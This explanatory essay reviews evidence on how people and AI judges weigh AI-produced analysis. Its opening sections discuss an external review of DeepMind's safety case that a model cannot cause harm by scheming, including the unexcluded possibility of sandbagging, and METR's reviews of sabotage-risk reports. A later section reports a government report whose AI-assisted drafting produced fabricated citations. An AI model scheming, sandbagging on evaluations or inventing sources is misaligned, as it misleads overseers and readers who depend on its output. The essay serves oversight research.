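In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. They argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. To do so, they claimed, a model would need both situational awareness, or knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and the stealth abilities of the most skilled humans. They then used evaluations to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

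*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside team's review of the case. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a framework Bloomfield helped develop, and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They praised the case for its clear structure and its unusually open discussion of possible defeaters.

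The reviewers found several basic definitions missing. The case did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It also did not specify whether "the AI model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or across Google, which had about 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

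The most striking gap was in the support for a premise of the argument about stealth. DeepMind claimed that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and inferred that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but it was a short paragraph asserting that companies' oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, it contained no worked examples and no formal threat modelling, which would systematically work out how harm could occur.

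The reviewers then looked for counterexamples and found two software failures that caused large losses without anyone needing exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, causing losses of over $460 million.

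These examples weaken the premise but do not refute it. Knight Capital's losses were below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that oversight is better at stopping deliberate sabotage, since people can look for suspicious behaviour. The CrowdStrike example still matters because the damage came from a single change that ordinary controls failed to stop, so a saboteur with the same access might not need to stay hidden for long.

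Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also assessed how strongly the evaluation results supported the claims that the model lacked each ability. They chose not to report likelihood ratios because the estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they judged that the stealth results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached the same verdicts about situational awareness.

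They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A low score is weaker evidence of inability if the model might be sandbagging, because a capable model could also produce that score.

Six people examined the safety case closely, but the review did not measure whether technical labels make a safety case more convincing. Nobody knows whether "threat modelling and examples" persuaded any reader who would otherwise have doubted the premise. To find out, researchers could give some reviewers the original label and others a plainer one, such as "comparison with human employees", and ask both groups how well supported the premise was. The team also had no comparison group that reviewed the case without Assurance 2.0, so the results can't show how much the framework helped.

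It would be unfair to blame DeepMind for every gap. The reviewers judged a document that may have been exploratory research by the standard for a deployment decision, and they said its shortcomings reflected the state of the field. They had only the published material and limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. DeepMind may have some of what they could not find.

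### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The work of Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues is most comparable to that of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and a later report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Barrett and colleagues write that their work differed because they had limited engagement with the developer and also recommended how to carry out such reviews.

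Close contact with a developer can save reviewers a lot of work. The DeepMind team had to write its own definition of severe harm, work out how the model might cause it and guess where the company would use the model. The team says that with a faster exchange, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before continuing.

But reviewers who work closely with a developer may also adopt its view of the problem. To guard against this, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers identify the main risks and the weakest parts of a case for themselves before reading the developer's assessment. That takes time, and four person-months covered only one round of review. Developers under commercial pressure will want quicker answers, and a hurried reviewer is more likely to accept a label like "threat modelling and examples" without checking the evidence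 behind it.

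## AI-assisted policy analysis

A ministry deciding whether to tighten inspections of chemical plants could ask an AI system to write the case for the change, to summarise past accident reports, or to estimate which plants are most likely to fail. The official reading the result can check some of these outputs more fully than others, so an AI label may also have different effects in each case.

When AI writes an argument, the official can judge most of the reasoning on the page. The experiments on news suggest that labelling AI as the author would make the text slightly less credible. A summary is harder to judge, because the official can't see what the AI left out or misread without going back to the accident reports. An AI label might make the summary seem careless, or the machine heuristic might make it seem impartial. None of the experiments described below tested a labelled summary.

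An official usually can't check a forecast or a score until the outcome is known. Here the label describes a method, so algorithm appreciation and automation bias seem more likely than when the label is applied to an argument. The wording used to describe a result could add to the effect. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes a way for policymakers to explore their options with generative AI, and warns that people could misinterpret the method's "optimal" policies, which are optimal only in a mathematical sense.

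### AI-written arguments for a policy

The most direct test of AI-written policy arguments is *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, in which Gallegos and colleagues surveyed 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message in favour of one of four policies that few people have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a policy expert did, and a third was told nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

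Support moved by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no detectable difference. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (95% CI from 2.89 less to 0.80 more) and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it. An AI label might weaken a message a little, but the results rule out a reduction large enough to remove most of the message's effect.

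There were two hints of a penalty for the AI label. Older participants responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed the label, the overall gap between the two labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. But this removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

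Both labels also claimed expertise, and a label saying only "written by AI" might have impressed people less than "expert AI model". Among people who saw no label, 31% already thought AI had written the message. The experiment included no deliberately weak arguments, so it can't show whether the label affects people's ability to tell good arguments from bad.

A British experiment did find that an AI label made an article seem less credible. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt used a panel of adults recruited from randomly selected addresses, which represents the public better than a group of volunteers. In mid-2024, 3,861 people read an article, styled like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment people receive whether or not they work. For about half, the article ended with an AI icon and a note that ChatGPT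 had generated it.

| Outcome | Scale | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the article | 5 points | −0.16 |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | 4 points | −0.10 |
| Support for the policy | 5 points | −0.02 |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | 5 points | −0.01 |

Only the first two effects were statistically significant. About half the participants had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. Reading it shrank the loss of perceived accuracy from roughly 0.24 points to 0.08 (calculated from the published estimates), although the researchers had expected it to make the label more damaging. They suggest that some of the penalty came from unfamiliarity with the technology. If so, the penalty may be smaller among officials who use AI every day.

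### Why credibility and persuasion can diverge

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may have especially little effect on AI-written arguments because these arguments tend to rely on evidence and logic, which people find credible from any source. For example, if a message points out that colleges earn large sums from unpaid athletes, a reader can weigh that fact without trusting whoever wrote it.

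Existing views also limit how much any article can change people's opinions. Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy depends on fairly stable political beliefs, while interest is an immediate reaction to what someone has just read. But they measured support only once, after people had read the article. If the article changed few minds, the label could not have made it much less persuasive. The American result is stronger evidence because opinions clearly changed.

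A third explanation is that a small loss of credibility produces a loss of persuasion too small to detect. If the AI label made readers discount a message by a tenth, the average shift in the American experiment would fall from about 9.7 points to 8.8, but the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 3 points. The gap they found between the AI and human labels was about the size this discount would produce, although it could also be due to chance.

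Ratings can also understate an effect. The American Marketing Association reported that the preference for human advice is stronger among people who must act on it, so an official who must sign off on a policy might be more reluctant to rely on AI than their rating of the text suggests.

### Experiments with public officials

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023 on whether people defer to algorithms in public-sector decisions. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's, so the experiments showed no sign of automation bias.

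The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whichever source the prediction came from. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to both biases.

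*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers, who read about crimes such as a cash machine robbery and chose between two places to intercept the suspects, one of which an AI system recommended. The researchers knew from earlier interviews with police which location most officers would consider sensible. On a seven-point scale, officers' trust in the recommendation averaged 5.25 when it matched that professional judgment and 4.87 when it didn't. Adding a short explanation of the AI's choice made no significant difference.

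Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust AI recommendations only if these confirm what they already think. This conclusion is too strong, because even recommendations that didn't confirm officers' views scored above the midpoint of the scale. The difference also need not reflect confirmation bias, since an officer who knows that robbers usually escape by motorway has good reason to doubt advice that ignores the motorway. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of the advice.

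### Risk scores in child welfare meetings

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of real meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. Some teams had access to a statistical tool that scored each child's risk of being removed from home within two years, on a scale from 1 to 20. These teams looked at the score after reaching an initial decision.

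When the score agreed with the team's decision, the caseworkers moved on, and the researchers found no case in which anyone questioned it. Caseworkers dismissed scores near the middle of the range as uninformative. When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away, for example by saying the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or had no information about the current allegation. High scores changed only two decisions.

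Several of the teams' criticisms were correct, even though criticising only the scores they disagreed with looks like confirmation bias. The tool used no information from the current report, and even a child with the highest score had only a 35% chance of removal within two years. The score also didn't measure what the caseworkers had to decide, which was whether this particular allegation needed investigation. A team could reasonably screen out a report that contained nothing new, even if the child was high-risk.

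Caseworkers' uncritical acceptance of scores that matched their own judgment is more worrying. A caseworker who believes that the tool overweights family history should also discount a high score for a family with a long history, even when already inclined to investigate. A score that agrees with a decision can seem to support it independently even when both relied on the same old records. The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and the study covered a single county soon after the tool was introduced, so other agencies may behave differently.

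### Military cadets and claims of testing

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared AI advice with human advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers told them either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training for the task or that this was still under way. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

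Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to how often either group changed their answers. The cadets, however, changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Relying on testing is sensible, because it is usually better evidence of accuracy than the name of the source. But in this experiment the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, so the cadets couldn't use the claim about testing to judge it. An official who reads that a forecasting tool has undergone "extensive testing" similarly can't judge its accuracy until they see the results.

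The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all such trials, including those with correct advice. Looking only at trials with incorrect advice, and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Military education could explain the difference, but so could other differences between cadets and civilians, or the three years between the surveys.

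Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include trials where a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. For the cadets, it comes from 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice that the design would produce (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524).

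### From frontline decisions to policy advice

None of these studies found that officials or future officers trusted advice more because it came from a machine. That is reassuring about labels, but *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews evidence that people usually override algorithmic advice in the wrong cases, and that US judges who override it typically make outcomes worse. In the later study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, which suggests that the effect of overriding it varies between individuals.

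The studies also concerned decisions about individual people or aircraft, which differ from policy analysis in ways that could matter. Research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on decision aids, while having to answer to others reduces automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A policy analyst summarising a hundred studies by the next morning has a complex task and little time. The caseworkers' direct knowledge of the subject gave them grounds to question a score, and the analyst may lack such knowledge.

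*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that 75% of public-sector workers who used generative AI were optimistic about it in their field, compared with under 40% of those who didn't. Using AI may make people more optimistic, or optimists may be more likely to try it. Either way, the officials most likely to commission an AI-assisted analysis may also be the ones most inclined to trust it.

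### Fabricated references in a government report

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The report cost about A$440,000. After the department published it, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic work that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to refund part of the fee.

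The original report did not disclose the use of AI, so an AI label can't have made its readers more trusting. They may have relied on Deloitte's reputation, assumed that someone else had checked the footnotes, or not read them. A label might have helped by making them more suspicious, but only if they had looked up the references. Lowering their rating of the whole report by a fraction of a point, as the British participants did with their article, would not have revealed which sources were false.

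Checking whether a reference exists takes a few minutes and little expertise, but checking whether it supports the claim attached to it takes much longer. AI-written text can cite real sources that do not support its claims. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. The recommendations may have had enough other support, or the false references may never have contributed to them. A reviewer could find out by removing the disputed sources and checking what evidence remained for each recommendation.

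## Evaluations written or scored by AI models

AI models now produce some of the evidence that people use to judge other AI models. Suppose the chemical plant's owner wants an AI assistant to advise operators during emergencies. The developer could have one model write 500 test questions, a second score the assistant's answers as safe or unsafe, and a third summarise the results for a safety reviewer. The second model is a model judge, an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems.

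The reviewer might see only that the assistant answered 94% of the questions safely. That figure depends on which emergencies the questions cover and whether a vague answer counts as safe, even though it looks like a measurement. The summary may also leave out that most of the unsafe answers concerned fires. If the developer puts the figure in a safety case, the reviewer needs to know who or what made these choices.

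### How a score can hide a judgment

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice with model judges, borrows a framework from the social sciences. An evaluator starts with a broad concept such as safety, defines it specifically, chooses an indicator and uses that indicator to produce scores. Here the indicator is a model judge, and its scores are a valid measurement only if they provide meaningful information about the concept as the evaluator defined it.

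An AI judge can give very consistent scores and still miss changes that should alter its verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compared how judges reacted to edits that should change a verdict and edits that should not. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when they should, but only 0.319 for changing it when they should. Such a judge could miss the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one.

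*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a score with a misleading label. A model judge counted hallucinations, or false statements, by AI agents working together, but it also counted statements in which an agent reported a teammate's error. An agent that wrote "my teammate said the valve was open, but it was closed" could therefore have raised the hallucination score by correcting a mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the problem when the researchers scored the judges' labels in the same way, so a better model would not have fixed it.

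Even people sometimes disagree about how to apply a definition. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. Agreement was 0.52 between a model judge and a human and 0.54 between two humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both humans chose the same category out of four, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Reducing the categories to whether the model kept or dropped its claim raised this to 85.2%, so the judge's apparent accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers defined the categories.

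Researchers often have people check a sample of an AI judge's scores. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems' data analysis, people marked 450 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 419. In 22 of the 31 disagreements, the judge had accepted an answer that people rejected, so it was slightly too lenient. For *Not What, But How* (2026), people saw each of the judge's labels and marked it correct or incorrect. This check is weaker because people who see the label first may just accept it.

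### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people can check answers from a model that knows more than they do. In a preliminary study, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but the people it assisted were right 69% of the time. Others who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

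The main study gave its participants, 106 British freelancers, more time and better resources. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated which answer was right, then read an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, and revised their estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and revised their estimate again. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants ended up right on 74%, or 73% if they also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer.

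Participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer the model gave. Since they scored slightly below the model on average, they must have abandoned correct answers at least as often as they corrected wrong ones. Their confidence in the model's answers rose after their research, even when the answers were wrong, though by less.

One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but weak evidence if the search would probably have missed a contradiction anyway. Suppose research finds an apparent contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Then finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.70, or about 1.29, and should raise 75% confidence in the answer to only 79%, while finding one should lower it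 to 50%.

Someone who weighs evidence correctly will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but on average their confidence in wrong answers should not rise. With these invented figures, confidence should fall to 50% for 30% of the wrong answers and rise to 79% for the other 70%, for an average of about 71%. The participants' average confidence did rise, which suggests that they gave too much weight to information that fitted the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias.

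The study doesn't show how much of the rise came from seeing the model's answer first, because no group did the research without seeing that answer. In addition, the model was wrong on only twelve questions, and easily available information may have been misleading for some of them.

The study also doesn't show that an AI label made the answers more credible, because no participant received the same answers attributed to a human expert. Every participant knew that the answers came from AI and had read that they were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Deferring to a source with that record can be sensible, whatever its label. One participant gave this reason, writing that "more often than not, AI is correct".

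The suggestions that some participants received are an example of a model writing questions to test its own work. For each of the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, an expert judged whether each of its six suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, only 39% would, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. The suggestions didn't reduce participants' confidence in wrong answers, but they made confidence in right answers rise less.

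Earlier research had been more encouraging. In a 2022 study by Bowman and others, people working with a language model answered factual questions better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest that people may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, while the model is right on 70% of questions of every kind:

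person alone = 40% + (60% × 25%) = 55%

person and model = 40% + (60% × 70%) = 82%

Together, the person and the model beat the model's 70% without anyone checking the model's reasoning. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. In the 2022 data, people who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, which fits this explanation. But people probably wrote more messages about harder questions, so the extra messages may not have caused the errors.

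Current models are much more accurate than GPT-4. Deferring to them is therefore more likely to give a correct answer, but their remaining errors are probably harder for a non-expert to find. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple forms of assistance and that experts might do better than their participants.

### When two model judges agree

If people can't check a judge's conclusions, a developer might use a second judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this with 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI responses. The comparisons covered 33 pairs of systems, drawn from nine systems in total, and the human votes clearly favoured one system in 23 of those pairs.

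Two inexpensive judges, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each favoured the same system as the human voters in 22 of these 23 pairs. Both were wrong about the same pair. If their errors had been independent, their agreement would have been powerful evidence. Each judge's conclusion would multiply the odds of being right by 22:

odds with independent errors = 1 × 22 × 22 = 484 to 1, or 99.8%

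In fact, Gemini agreed with Claude on all 22 pairs that Claude got right and on the one it got wrong. Agreement was therefore certain in either case, and its likelihood ratio was 1:

likelihood ratio of Gemini's agreement = (22/22) / (1/1) = 1

odds after both conclusions = 22 × 1 = 22 to 1, or 96%

Someone who had seen Claude's conclusion learned nothing from Gemini's. One shared error is too little data to prove that the two judges would always fail together. But if each had made its one error on a random pair out of the 23, they would have erred on the same pair only about 4% of the time.

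Agreement was more useful when the first judge was poor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on only 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven. Claude agreed with all seven correct conclusions and only one of the seven wrong ones, so its agreement had a likelihood ratio of 7. However, the two models shared a conclusion on only eight pairs. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. Without human votes, a developer couldn't tell from agreement alone whether the second judge was rejecting a poor judge's errors or repeating a good judge's errors.

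"Right" here means only that the judge agreed with voters, who can prefer a pleasant answer to an accurate one. Two larger Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, agreed with voters less often than Haiku did. They may have been worse judges, or they may have given accuracy more weight than voters did. Individual votes are also noisy. Han and Kim cite a September 2026 analysis by the Arena team, which found that when twelve judges unanimously preferred one response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

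Larger panels of judges have the same problem. If r is the average correlation between the judges' errors, researchers can estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and instructions were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34). The panel of 21 still outperformed every judge in it, so combining judges can help. However, a reviewer who reads that "21 AI judges agreed"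 should not treat their agreement as 21 separate opinions.

### Fake citations

Model judges might share errors partly because they respond to the same irrelevant features. *BiasScope* (2026) uses the term "authority bias" when a judge gives too much weight to famous sources or phrases such as "studies show" and neglects whether the content is accurate. Researchers can test for this bias by adding invented sources to an answer without changing its claim. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a language model added fake citations to wrong answers. But it also rewrote the right answers in a more casual or hesitant style, so the design can't isolate the effect of the citations.

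Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, used a cleaner two-by-two design. They gave seven language models true and false claims with real or fake citations, and compared the results with those for the same claims without citations. Fake citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points, though they should have lowered it if the appearance of authority simply made the models more likely to accept a claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged 32% of true claims without a citation and 47% with a fake one. For GPT 5.4 mini, the figures were 18% and 37%.

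Fake citations reduced errors on false claims in Haiku, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B but increased them in three other models. In the first group, the citations seem to have raised the criterion for accepting a claim, so the models accepted fewer claims, whether true or false. Similarly, in *Beyond Accuracy*, detailed accounts of how someone had verified a recommendation made models reject correct recommendations more often. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference, which is also hard to explain if the models simply defer to authority.

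The error rates depend on how the researchers scored answers that accepted a true claim but doubted its fake citation, which is a sensible response. They used another model to score the answers. Its scores agreed well with those of human markers on a sample of 1,500 answers (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it could not look up whether a source existed.

### Labels that name the author

Telling a model judge who wrote a text can also change the score it gives. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini most favoured answers attributed to an expert, then those attributed to a human, a language model and an unknown source, in that order. In a larger study, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each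 model rated every statement with ten different descriptions of its source, giving 192,000 ratings.

Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for almost every combination of models. Attributing a statement to a language model changed the average by less than one percentage point. Three models agreed slightly less with this attribution, and OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more.

Nationality mattered far more. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. In one example, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the source was "a person" to 0% when it was "a person from China". The explanation it generated was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The score seems to have depended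 on whether the view suited its supposed author instead of whether the argument was sound.

Newer models also respond to labels. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in identical documents with filenames such as "Document_from_Claude" and "Document_from_Sergey". On 90 AI-written texts, all three gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower out of 10 when the filename included an AI's name rather than a human's. On four documents that Popov had written himself, GPT and Gemini gave lower scores under AI filenames than under human or neutral ones, while Claude gave higher scores.

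The effects on some individual documents were larger than these averages. Changing the filename moved Claude's average score for one of Popov's documents by as much as 0.85 points, which is 44% of the gap between its average scores for the best and worst documents. Gemini scored one document 0.24 points higher with the name "Chen" than with "Sergey", but another 0.35 points lower. A developer who checked only a label's average effect could conclude that the label hardly mattered, even though it changed some documents' scores.

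Labels could matter most when a developer's model judges its own work. In Chae, Kim and colleagues' *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated sets of story ideas that models had selected from a fixed list, which removed differences in writing style. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than sets labelled "another language model", and the true source made no significant difference.

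Without labels, the judges seemed to prefer their own selections, but this preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for quality and for two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. However, hiding the author's name may not prevent such a preference when the work is written text. In Popov's study, even without a name, GPT scored texts by its own model family 0.34 points higher than expected, and Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher. Claude scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower than expected.

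### Human and machine advisers

People sometimes give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm, so researchers have tested whether language models do the same. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms for 27 tasks. All eight rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

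The same models behaved differently when they had to place a bet. They saw ten past predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half of the trials, so a good judge would have bet on them equally often. But when the task was predicting students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time. Most models were more likely to identify the better predictor when it was the algorithm.

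Both biases had weakened by January 2026, when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The average difference in trust ratings was close to zero, although the models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. They were also much better at choosing the stronger predictor, and their remaining tendency to bet on the algorithm was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Because the results changed this much in less than two years of model development, they may not apply to the models now in use.

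Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, tested the term "machine learning" directly. They had GPT-4 combine pairs of predictions and measured how much weight it gave each one. GPT-4 gave predictions labelled "human" about 1.5 percentage points less weight than unlabelled ones, while the "machine learning" label made no significant difference. The result gives no sign that the label adds credibility, though GPT-4 is now an old model.

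### Models as mock jurors

A model that responds to irrelevant labels could still judge evidence more carefully than a person. Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, had language models play jurors in a case based on a 2020 experiment by Garrett and colleagues. The researchers varied how the firearms examiner worded the conclusion and whether a lawyer cross-examined the examiner. They also gave some of the models extra information about forensic science.

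The models convicted in only 9.4% of 5,600 runs. Pompedda and colleagues concluded that the models evaluated the evidence better than the human jurors had. Verdicts varied sensibly with the strength of the examiner's wording, and cross-examination lowered the models' ratings of guilt and scientific credibility. Models with forensic knowledge were even more cautious about claims of a match.

Caution alone doesn't show good judgment, since a juror who always acquitted would look even more cautious. The models' response to the examiner's wording is better evidence, because it suggests that they distinguished strong claims from weak ones. But the case was fictional, so there was no correct verdict to compare with theirs. The 5,600 runs also repeated each version of the case 200 times with the same kind of model, so the averages are precise, but the 200 answers aren't independent opinions. The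 testimony came from a human examiner, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have been as cautious about a match reported by an algorithm.

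## Which debiasing methods have held up

A useful debiasing method has to help reviewers tell sound results from bad ones. A method that only made them distrust anything labelled "AI" would lead them to reject sound results too.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when AI advice contradicts a person's first answer. Someone who was right can keep their answer or over-rely on the AI and switch to a wrong one. Someone who was wrong can switch to the AI's correct answer or keep their own. General suspicion of AI prevents some over-reliance, but it also leads more people to keep wrong answers.

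Overall accuracy can hide this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With a richer display of the advice, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice, up from 67.8%, but also 64.6% of the wrong advice, up from 56.2%. Their share of good responses rose from about 62% to 67%, mainly because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time, following its advice at the same rates would have lowered that share from about 50% to 46%.

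A single experiment that measured a method's effect on students minutes later is also a poor basis for changing how an agency works. A method deserves more confidence if other experiments have found the same effect, if it has worked on professionals, or if its effect has lasted for weeks.

### Training against confirmation bias

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested training on people whose work resembles an overseer's. In autumn 2022, 71 analysts attended the closing conference of a European country's national risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and impact of dangers such as floods and terrorism. The 56 who gave usable answers made up more than half of all such analysts in the country. The researchers also trained master's students in risk programmes, 116 of whom gave usable answers.

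The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, then worked together on Carter Racing, a business case based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Before and after the training, they answered questions about how they would test a rule or find the cause of an outcome. The researchers counted an answer as biased if the participant looked for evidence that would confirm the idea rather than evidence that could disprove it.

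The analysts showed less bias than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to national risk. Bias fell by a similar amount in both groups, roughly a third of the standard deviation of individual changes (calculated from the published F statistic). After training, the analysts still gave biased answers to at least 35% of the questions and the students to at least 45%.

Everyone received the training, so practice with the questions may explain some of the improvement. The second questionnaire also came straight after the exercise, so the study can't show whether the effect lasted.

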